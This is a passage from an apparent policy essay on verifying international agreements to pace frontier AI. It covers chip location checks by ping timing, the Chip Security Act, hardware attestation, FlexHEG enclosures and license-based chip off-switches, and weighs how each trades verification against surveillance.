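That example also reveals a disagreement about scope. The strict threshold, 10^24 FLOP, is the amount of compute Barnett thought would eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. A hundred chips are far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues would oversee. If the danger begins at 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for clusters that a university or a medium-sized company could own.

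Cheats might also split a large training run into small pieces. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government evading a ban would train covertly across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, and that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centers. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split runs this way with little loss of efficiency, so they apply their scheme to small data centers too. Baker and colleagues would count scattered chips as one cluster if a single party controlled them, but a verifier would still have to find the sites and discover that the same party controlled them.

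Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. Depending on its goals, an agreement might have to cover these chips too, or limit their AI abilities in the hardware. Restricting chips at the factory would be much less intrusive than monitoring people's computers, but it would still affect ordinary buyers.

The case for narrow checks is therefore strongest for an agreement made soon about the largest models. It weakens as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, as Barnett predicted it would.

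### Distrust between states and fear of the state

Most of these researchers were not mainly trying to answer Belrose or Barnett. Scher and Thiergart say their work can be read as an answer to how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. Harack and colleagues address the tradeoff between transparency and security, since a state may make itself less secure by proving its compliance. David Manheim, who challenged Belrose's estimate in 2023, co-wrote the Oxford report, but the main political problem it addresses is still rivalry between governments.

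Baker and colleagues fall in between. They want checks that work against states determined to hide violations, and they use confidentiality mainly to prevent theft of models, data and code. But they also present excluding small-scale computing as a limit on government overreach, and they discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. Only Gloria Z, among these authors, makes mass surveillance a central concern.

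A verification system could fully satisfy two rival governments and still serve their citizens badly, because each government wants proof about the other's data centers and protection for its own secrets, but may not object to watching its own population. But limiting the checks to large data centers would spare private users, regardless of the designers' intent. A mechanism built for distrustful states can therefore help answer the surveillance objection, though someone has to show separately that it also protects citizens.

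### How the idea reached AI companies in 2026

Until 2026, research institutes and universities had produced most of this work. On June 4 that year, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic added verification to the company's plans in *When AI builds itself*. It describes how AI was speeding up AI development and argues that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI. Favaro and Clark promised that the Anthropic Institute would research and help build the systems this would require.

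Favaro and Clark also wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if such systems existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic did not commit to stopping alone. They explained that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. They were concerned about distrust between laboratories and between countries. They mentioned authoritarian surveillance as a possible misuse of advanced AI, but did not discuss whether verification might encourage it.

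On July 28, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement in which they asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. According to Simon Willison, the statement had 1,324 signatories by early August.

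In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the letter's signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and had not yet asked anyone to slow down. The letter, which he reproduced in full, does not mention privacy or surveillance, or use the word "verification". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

One signatory, Dean Ball, had argued in 2025 that a ban on superintelligence might create a governmental cartel. He had since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent. He thought coordination could start with the United States and China, without a global mechanism. That would remove one reason for a world authority, at least at first.

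The requests became more urgent in September, when the lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety wrote a letter calling on the laboratories to immediately establish a shared pacing framework with terms that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond preparing an option to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

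According to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei suggested that all AI laboratories accept "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who would verify their safety practices. He also wanted democracies to coordinate safety standards, and thought a proper slowdown would probably need a global effort that included authoritarian countries. Evaluators inside a company would raise questions about trade secrets, but they would not require monitoring the public. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed with proposed principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic.

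Policy groups also presented verification mainly as a solution to rivalry with China. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a response to the July statement, argued that verification would let both countries pace AI without naively trusting each other. IFP, an American policy institute, recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

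In June, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) raised the older objection that an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing and communications worldwide. Neither Favaro and Clark's article nor the July statement answers it.

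## Whether a chip can show where it is without showing what it does

Location verification means checking which region a chip is in. In early December 2026, leaders of the US Congress agreed to put a location verification bill, the Chip Security Act, into the annual defense package. The bill is meant to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China and is unrelated to an AI pause. But the method is relevant to the surveillance objection, because it can show where a chip is without examining what the chip is doing.

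### How the timing of a reply limits distance

The leading method relies on "landmarks", which are trusted servers at known places, and on a secret key that the manufacturer stores in each chip. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which, as with attestation, rules out a recorded reply.
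4. The landmark multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The chip cannot be farther away than that.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a company in Singapore has bought chips that it is not allowed to send to China, and a landmark server in Singapore sends a request to one of them and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. The signal spent at most 2 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 400 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not reply over fiber in under 26 milliseconds.

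A strict verifier would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no equipment can exceed it. Glass slows light by about a third, but radio signals cross the air at nearly full speed. Under that assumption, the 4-millisecond reply places the chip within 600 km, and a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17.3 milliseconds to reply.

| Round trip | Farthest possible distance over fiber | Farthest possible distance by any link | Does it rule out Shenzhen? |
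|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went by fiber |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

A fast reply can show that a chip is within the permitted area, but a slow one does not prove that anyone moved it, because congestion, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the round trip. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the strict limit on the chip's distance, so the landmark can repeat the check and use the fastest reply. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the distance limit for each one.

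The task is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about 0.9 milliseconds. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published an early study of these methods, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It distinguishes finding a chip that could be anywhere from the easier problem of showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country. IAPS found unresolved difficulties with the first problem but thought the second was probably worth solving as soon as possible.

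Timing locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, which is enough to tell many countries apart. The imprecision is an advantage for owners who value secrecy. Satellite navigation would be far more precise, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data center, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

Timing checks depend on the key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer from the permitted place, so MIRI's warning about stolen keys applies here too. IAPS also cautions that if some landmarks estimate distance from ordinary internet delays, an owner with an unusually fast private line could mislead them. Using the strict limit avoids this problem but gives a less precise location. IAPS concludes that timing checks, together with a central registry of chips, would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most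 cheats other than governments.

### What a location check reveals

The chip's reply to the landmark reveals which chip answered, its network address, that it is switched on, and how far away it could be, but not which model it is running or what anyone has typed into a chatbot. IAPS says that its mechanisms would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because they would let owners make claims that others could verify. That describes a voluntary scheme well, but owners have much less choice if a law requires them to reply.

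Many such replies together reveal more than one does. IAPS suggests that regulators could look for large groups of chips in the same area, which might be training AI models, and roughly estimate the size of the model. Its example is the reporting rule in the 2023 American executive order, which applied to clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A map of such clusters would interest a rival company or a foreign military. It would offer some evidence of what the chips were doing, though it would not identify anybody who used the models.

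IAPS compares location checks to a system in which each mobile phone sends the network an identifying number and the network can reject phones reported stolen. The comparison is imperfect for privacy because a phone's location shows where its owner goes, while a data-center chip's location shows where a company installed equipment. That difference would matter less if governments extended the checks to personal computers.

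IAPS also describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working or loses some of its capabilities when nobody can verify its location. Manufacturers already do something similar with printer cartridges. Region locking goes beyond verification, because whoever operates the system could also disable the chip.

### Cost, trials and the 2026 assessment

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later, higher estimate from IAPS, that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the top figure is small for this industry, at about half a percent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in a single recent quarter from selling less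 advanced chips in China.

Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, which can prove their identity with a built-in key. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google cloud servers, which suggests that a working system might not need many new servers.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, may already routinely use a similar system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say the company tracks its own AI chips across its data centers to guard against theft. But Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings, so its experience shows that a willing owner can run such a system and provides little evidence of how well it would work against an owner who wanted to deceive it.

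The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It judged the available methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and rated pings and physical inspections best. CSET found pings more robust than other remote location methods, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video. Pings also become cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows, so CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

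CSET also said that a single body should keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, because chips change hands and a seller may not know where a later buyer has taken them. An independent operator should own the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would certify this operator. Companies could choose their own methods at first, and the bureau could later require whichever worked best.

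CSET supports the idea with reservations. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that "significant shortcomings", which have received too little attention, limit the checks' potential effectiveness and overall value. A useful lead may justify the expense for a customs agency, but a government that had stopped developing AI because it trusted a treaty would want much firmer evidence.

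### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require makers of AI chips to build location-verification technology into the chips before exporting them. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

One of the eight was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. According to Reuters, he originally planned to go further, with regulators both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said the tracking technology was readily available, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

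*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, found that the draft Act excluded consumer hardware and prohibited any feature that could weaken a chip's cybersecurity or disable the chip without due process. More invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down or collecting data about its operation, would have to wait for a feasibility study. Because the bill would leave home computers alone, it addresses part of the surveillance objection. But a future Congress could still approve the measures that the draft postponed.

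In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, joined other trade groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated.

The proposal also appears to have worried Chinese officials, who questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia summed up its position in a statement as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Transformer pointed out that neither timing checks nor the Act requires a backdoor or a kill switch. In Transformer's view, Nvidia saw tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem because either could make foreign customers distrust its products.

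In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips are performing at different data centers and can also indicate which country the chips are in. At the time, Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year after the Act becomes law, rather than the 180 days in the 2025 version, to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that companies export. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip.

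The revised bill would let the Commerce Department accept inspections or companies' own declarations instead of pings, and these would provide very different levels of assurance. A company's declaration that its chips are still in Malaysia is only as reliable as the company. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, adds that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so an owner could remove evidence before the inspectors arrived.

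That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, Foster said Nvidia had privately told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account of the company's reaction in technical discussions: "yeah, of course we can do this."

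Foster's account is limited evidence. He sponsors the bill, and he said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Two weeks later, on November 30, Nvidia gave his claim some support by saying it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that the Bureau of Industry and Security can audit them. Nick Patience, who writes about the AI industry, put the software's coverage at more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is a small share of the world's total, but it moves location checking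 from demonstrations into commercial use.

Nvidia made this announcement under heavy political pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but on December 3, 2026, he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his prepared testimony, he said that Fleet Intelligence would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop the trade alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

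By then the Act was close to passing. In July, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, lawmakers had moved to add it and two other export measures to the defense bill, which led Beijing to complain about the threat to global supply chains. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the measures on the day of Huang's hearing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The Act's prospects were good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but on December 4 congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

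### How well the objections stand up

Nvidia requires some of its customers to use tracking, so the industry's broad claim that tracking may be infeasible is now hard to defend. The narrower claim that the original 180-day deadline was too short is more plausible. Critics of the deadline argued that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's own documents show that the necessary key is already in its processors. IAPS thought a rollout might take as little as six months. The design cycle matters much less if a software update is enough.

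The objection that the technology is "untested" is harder to dismiss. Fleet Intelligence has run mainly for customers who wanted to manage their own equipment, whereas a smuggler has reason to interfere with it or disconnect the chips. We can't know how often smugglers would succeed until it is used on chips whose owners don't cooperate. CSET's proposed trial period is a reasonable response because it would let companies test their methods before the government chose one. Demanding proof at global scale first could delay any requirement indefinitely.

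Foreign buyers may also reject chips that report to a system under American supervision. If enough of them turned to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei, the United States would lose sales and its ability to track the chips. Transformer noted that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. IAPS, and later Baker and colleagues, argued that better checks could reduce the need for broad export bans.

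Buyers' privacy concerns depend on which system they would have to use. A simple ping transmits little besides a signature. Fleet Intelligence also monitors performance, so a customer might reasonably ask whether American auditors could see that data as well as the chip's location. A law could address this by specifying what the auditors may collect. CSET's independent operator would also help by keeping the records from a chipmaker with commercial interests, though certification by an American agency might not reassure a foreign government.

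The most serious concern is that tracking could lead to control. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 that would require owners to have a license to operate advanced chips, and the system would verify the license before a chip could connect. This requirement resembles the part of his 2025 plan that the Act omitted. His reasoning is coherent, because a tracking system can report a stolen chip but cannot stop anyone from using it. But his proposal fits the pattern that Kapoor and Narayanan warned about, in which one control creates demand for the next. Congress would have to pass a separate law, and the proposal concerns advanced data-center chips rather than personal devices.

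### Why an AI agreement would need more

Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip has entered a forbidden country. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also need to know whether it was at a declared site, and ping timing alone is usually too imprecise for that. A chip shown to be within 400 km of a landmark could be in its declared data center or in a warehouse 50 km away. Inspectors could visit and count the chips, as Scher and Thiergart proposed, but the ping would then only help them decide where to look.

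Location checks help mainly with the last of the four ways a company might break an agreement, the undeclared cluster. A company that trained a forbidden model on chips at their declared site would pass every location check. Detecting this violation would require other tools, such as attestation and trusted execution environments.

Location checks, which rely on the timing of a chip's reply, also do not reveal who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing from a data center in Malaysia without moving any hardware. The Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on November 16, and another measure bound for the defense bill, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses the same loophole.

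Some chips would not reply. An owner might keep a cluster offline for legitimate security reasons, or to hide it. IAPS suggests that regulators treat unexplained silence as a reason to investigate, but a missing reply does not reveal where the chip is. Regulators would also need a registry to know which chips should have replied. Older chips and those from uncooperative manufacturers might not be able to take part.

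Finally, the American system works in one direction. The United States sets the rules, its agency audits the results, and foreign buyers have to comply if they want the chips. In an agreement between rivals, China would expect to check chips in Texas on the same terms as the United States checks chips in Guizhou. Each side would need to trust the keys inside the other's chips, and neither would accept landmarks that the other controlled. CSET's proposal for an independent operator is a possible starting point, but both governments would have to agree on the operator and accept that it would hold a rough map of their computing power.

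## Whether hardware can vouch for its use without exposing the work

Attestation is the most developed way to find out what a chip is running, which location checks cannot show. Companies already sell it to customers who want to hide their data from a cloud provider, but a treaty would need it to work even when the chip's owner is determined to cheat.

### How a server reports what it loaded

A server starts by running a chain of programs. A small program fixed permanently in the processor loads the firmware, the firmware loads the operating system, and the operating system starts the application. In a measured boot, the server takes a fingerprint of each program before running it and adds that fingerprint to a protected record:

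*new record = hash(old record + fingerprint of the next program)*

Here the plus sign joins two strings end to end. Changing any program in the chain, or the order in which the programs run, would change the final record. A verifier who knows the approved programs can calculate the correct record in advance.

Measured boot only records the software a chip loads at startup, whereas secure boot prevents the chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature. The chipmaker usually approves the software, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to give a verifier that power.

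The manufacturer also fuses a unique secret key into each chip and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine product. The chip uses this key to certify other keys, which sign its reports. Without the manufacturer's certificate, the verifier could not tell whether a genuine chip had signed a report.

The processor encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips, and holds the encryption key where no software can read it. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data, but can still see when and how often a program uses the memory.

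Early trusted execution environments protected one specially written program. Current versions can protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary software. AI models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of their computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's GPUs have their own protected mode and signed report, and encrypt their connection to the main processor. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the resulting loss of speed below 7% for a small Llama model with 8 billion weights, and near zero for one with 70 billion.

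### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a company declares that a server runs only an approved chatbot, with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. A treaty body wants to confirm this without reading anyone's conversations. The following procedure is adapted from one Gloria Z describes for private AI services.

1. The treaty body's experts read the program's source code, build the program themselves, and calculate the record that the server should report. Member governments must trust these experts to notice a hidden function. The experts must also be able to reproduce the finished program exactly, or the company could show them harmless code and run something else.
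2. The server starts, recording each program, and its GPUs start in their protected mode. Everyone must trust the makers of the main processor and the GPUs to have built chips that report accurately.
3. The treaty body sends a fresh random number, and the server returns signed reports from the processor and the GPUs. The treaty body traces the signatures back to the manufacturers. It must trust them to guard their keys, and must assume that the company has not extracted a key from a chip.
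4. The treaty body compares the reported record with the one it calculated, and checks that the firmware has no known flaws. It has to trust that the record covers every setting that matters. If the company could switch off the filter with a setting outside the record, a perfect match would prove very little.
5. The model's developer makes the same check before releasing the key that decrypts the model. The developer must trust the hardware to hide the model from the data center's operator.
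6. A user's app also checks the reports, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The user must trust the app, the hardware and the people who reviewed the software, because a badly written program could send copies of the prompts elsewhere without breaking any encryption.
7. The chatbot program logs how many requests it handles and how much computing they use, but not their text. The treaty body repeats its check at unpredictable times. It must still trust that nobody has altered the program since it started, because the signed record describes what the server loaded at the start.

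The treaty body ends up with signatures, fingerprints and totals, but no prompts. The gap that Gloria Z identified remains, because the operator could start a second virtual machine beside the first. Customers of a private chatbot can ignore this gap because they care only about the machine that receives their prompts. A treaty body would also need to approve the software that creates virtual machines, and use secure boot to keep the server from starting with any other software in its place. Baker and colleagues outline a permanent form of secure boot for this purpose.

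### Why a private chatbot is the easier case

The private AI services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp rely on much the same check that the user's app makes in this example. They are the best evidence that attestation can work for large numbers of ordinary people, but they also show where it tends to fail. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and stressed the danger of incomplete records, in which settings that affect the program's behavior are not measured.

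Some of these designs also protect individuals from being singled out. If a company publishes the fingerprint of every version of its software in a public log, it cannot secretly give one dissident a version that records conversations. Treaty software could be logged the same way, so citizens as well as governments could see what the approved program collects.

Locks and guards can keep a rogue technician away from a cloud company's machines, but under a treaty the adversary is the inspected party, which employs the guards. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, noted that Nvidia did not claim its protection was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. They thought attestation might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it, but probably not against a capable state with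 unrestricted access to the hardware.

Certifying test results falls between these cases. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites several projects that use trusted execution environments to certify a model's scores for performance, fairness or safety, with far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs require. The British pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined was similar. In both, the developer wants to pass on a result, but a treaty body would also have to worry about models the developer never submitted.

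### Chips that certify their own work

"Governable chips" have built-in security features that would help a regulator or a treaty partner check how their owners use them. One version extends attestation from the software a chip loaded to the work it did. Baker and colleagues call the result a workload certificate. It might show that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model generated a given text. Developers released a limited open-source version in 2023.

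Petrie and Aarne describe an approach from the company EQTY Lab. Keys in the main processor and the GPU sign both a record of the starting software and a temporary key, which then signs any code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can confirm how the developer trained the model, but also sees the developer's secrets. To keep those secrets confidential, engineers would have to automate the audit so that it revealed only a pass or fail. This is harder because the software would have to recognize every form a violation might take.

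A cheaper idea uses the counters already inside an H100, which measure its operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for finding faults and the owner can reach them through the firmware. Gloria Z points out that detailed performance readings have revealed secrets from protected areas, so the data that helps a verifier measure a chip's work may also reveal what the chip is working on.

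### A sealed supervisor beside each chip

Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would avoid relying on the AI chip's own report by sealing each chip in an enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor" that supervises it. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, developed the original concept. An early memo on Yoshua Bengio's website (2024) specified that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, gives the fullest account.

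The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside, where it could inspect the data and instructions passing in both directions. It could count the FLOP in a training run and sign the total. Many such devices could then combine their counts privately. If *n* devices counted *F*₁, *F*₂, … *F*ₙ operations for one model, they could reveal only whether

*F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*ₙ < *X*

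where *X* is the agreed limit. The verifier would learn that the developer had kept to the limit, but not the exact size of the run or how the developer carried it out.

If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of its secret keys. The parties could also set the device to destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. A less drastic enclosure would only show signs of tampering for inspectors to find later.

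The parties could have the guarantee processor only produce evidence, or also block forbidden work. They could require it to install an update every three months, for example, and to accept only updates signed by an agreed group, which might be the chip's owner alone or several governments. This flexibility is useful because nobody knows which AI rules will matter in five years, but it also allows a device installed to count operations to do more later. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, therefore required that the hardware provide no covert channel for surveillance. Petrie and Aarne likewise require that outsiders be able to check the device for secret surveillance or control functions, but that rule would not stop governments from openly agreeing to collect more.

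Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a complete system. They suggest that the added cost should usually be about 1 to 2%, although developers might tolerate 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the scheme. They want the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but building it into new AI chips would probably take longer. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace old ones in the most advanced AI work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Even if chipmakers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the new chips would have replaced the old ones around the end of 2028 at the earliest.

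Adding the device to existing servers would be faster. The network card, which handles traffic between servers, is a promising place for it, and some data-center owners already replace that card with their own version. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. But a retrofitted device is easier to separate from the chip, so it depends more on the enclosure.

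Engineers have started to build some of the parts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced about $4.1 million for projects to show the idea was feasible. The largest sums went to the companies Earendil and Amodo Design. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. Another grantee, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement, jonathan h describes its product as able to prevent nanometer-scale changes to a chip, but the company was then still hiring an engineer to design prototypes.

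The enclosure has some precedent. IBM and Private Machines sell sealed security processors with the highest rating under a US government standard, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. But AI chips produce a lot of heat, which an enclosure must let out without letting an attacker in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favors the idea, still calls FlexHEGs "conceptual".

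### Chips that stop without a license

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip license as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computing. Once that amount is used, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another license. Ansari summarizes a version from the research organization RAND in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari notes that Intel has used a similar method commercially to unlock extra features on its processors.

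The most detailed design is by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, with each block controlling a circuit that the chip needs. The process has four steps:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to whoever issues licenses.
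2. The issuer signs the number and returns it as a license.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its circuit and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas one clever attack might defeat a single lock. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The main design also stores no secret in the chip that a thief could steal, because the public key can check licenses but cannot create them.

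That makes the issuer's private key extremely valuable. Anyone who stole it could license every chip, and if every copy were lost, all the chips would eventually stop. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries and requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the key.

Unlike attestation, licenses would affect chips in a secret data center, which would stop working unless someone renewed their licenses. The issuer receives random numbers and could estimate how much a chip is working, but would see no models or prompts. A license may therefore intrude less on privacy than any of the other mechanisms, while giving its issuer the most power over the owner. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the prover issues its own licenses from machines that the verifier watches. The verifier could then notice a large secret cluster but could not shut anything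 down.

New licenses would not affect existing chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier would first have to find the relevant chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means. Nvidia might also have to build kill switches, which it has publicly rejected.

| Mechanism | Stage | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and encrypted memory for cloud customers | Commercial use | Nvidia's products and the private AI services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp |
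| Confidential tests of AI models | Field test | The UK AI Security Institute's pilot |
| Workload certificates | Laboratory prototype | Limited open-source software from 2023 |
| FlexHEG | Design on paper, with prototypes of some parts | The power-measurement device described by Petrie and Aarne |
| Licenses enforced by thousands of blocks | Design on paper | Petrie's circuit design |

### Hardware that outsiders cannot audit

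All these proposals assume that the chip does what its maker claims. An inspector can read a program's source code, but cannot look at a finished chip and confirm the purpose of its 80 billion transistors. The design is usually secret, and a factory could add something not in the design. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments in a treaty. Inviting inspectors into the factory would help them, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors.

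Proponents reply that the parties need only audit the components that handle security. A guarantee processor can be small and slow compared with an AI chip, so its makers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Open designs for security chips already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and some are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Inspectors could take apart randomly chosen devices and compare them with the published design. If a manufacturer had altered 1% of the devices, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered device about 95% of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognize the alteration.

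Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same calculation on all of them and accepting the majority result, so that one dishonest supplier could not falsify the answer alone. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that no single countermeasure is enough and recommends several layers of checks by neutral bodies. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid the problem with a system built from ordinary components, which guards and inspectors could protect without examining the silicon in depth.

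The reply is fairly convincing for a small new device, but less so for the AI chips already in use. Those chips would be hard to audit in the same way because their makers have strong commercial reasons to keep the designs secret.

### Dependence on the manufacturer's keys

Anyone who controls a manufacturer's signing keys could, in principle, produce a valid report for software that never ran, even without having the chip. The American companies Intel, AMD and Nvidia control the keys for most of the relevant hardware. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that the US government had not obtained those keys, and an American inspector checking Huawei's chips would have the same worry about the Chinese government.

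One answer is to require signatures from several parties, so that a forger would need all of them to cooperate. Another is to derive each chip's key from tiny physical irregularities that arise during manufacturing, so the maker does not have to generate and install it. Someone must still record which key belongs to which chip, so the parties would need to supervise that step. FlexHEG would go further and let them monitor the guarantee processor's supply chain, but they would have to agree to this before production began. Gloria Z lists the vendors' control of keys among the problems with no settled design.

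### Models that need many chips

The largest AI models do not fit on one GPU, and early versions of Nvidia's protection did not cover several GPUs working together. This was a serious limitation when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, and Ansari still listed it as the central limitation a year later.

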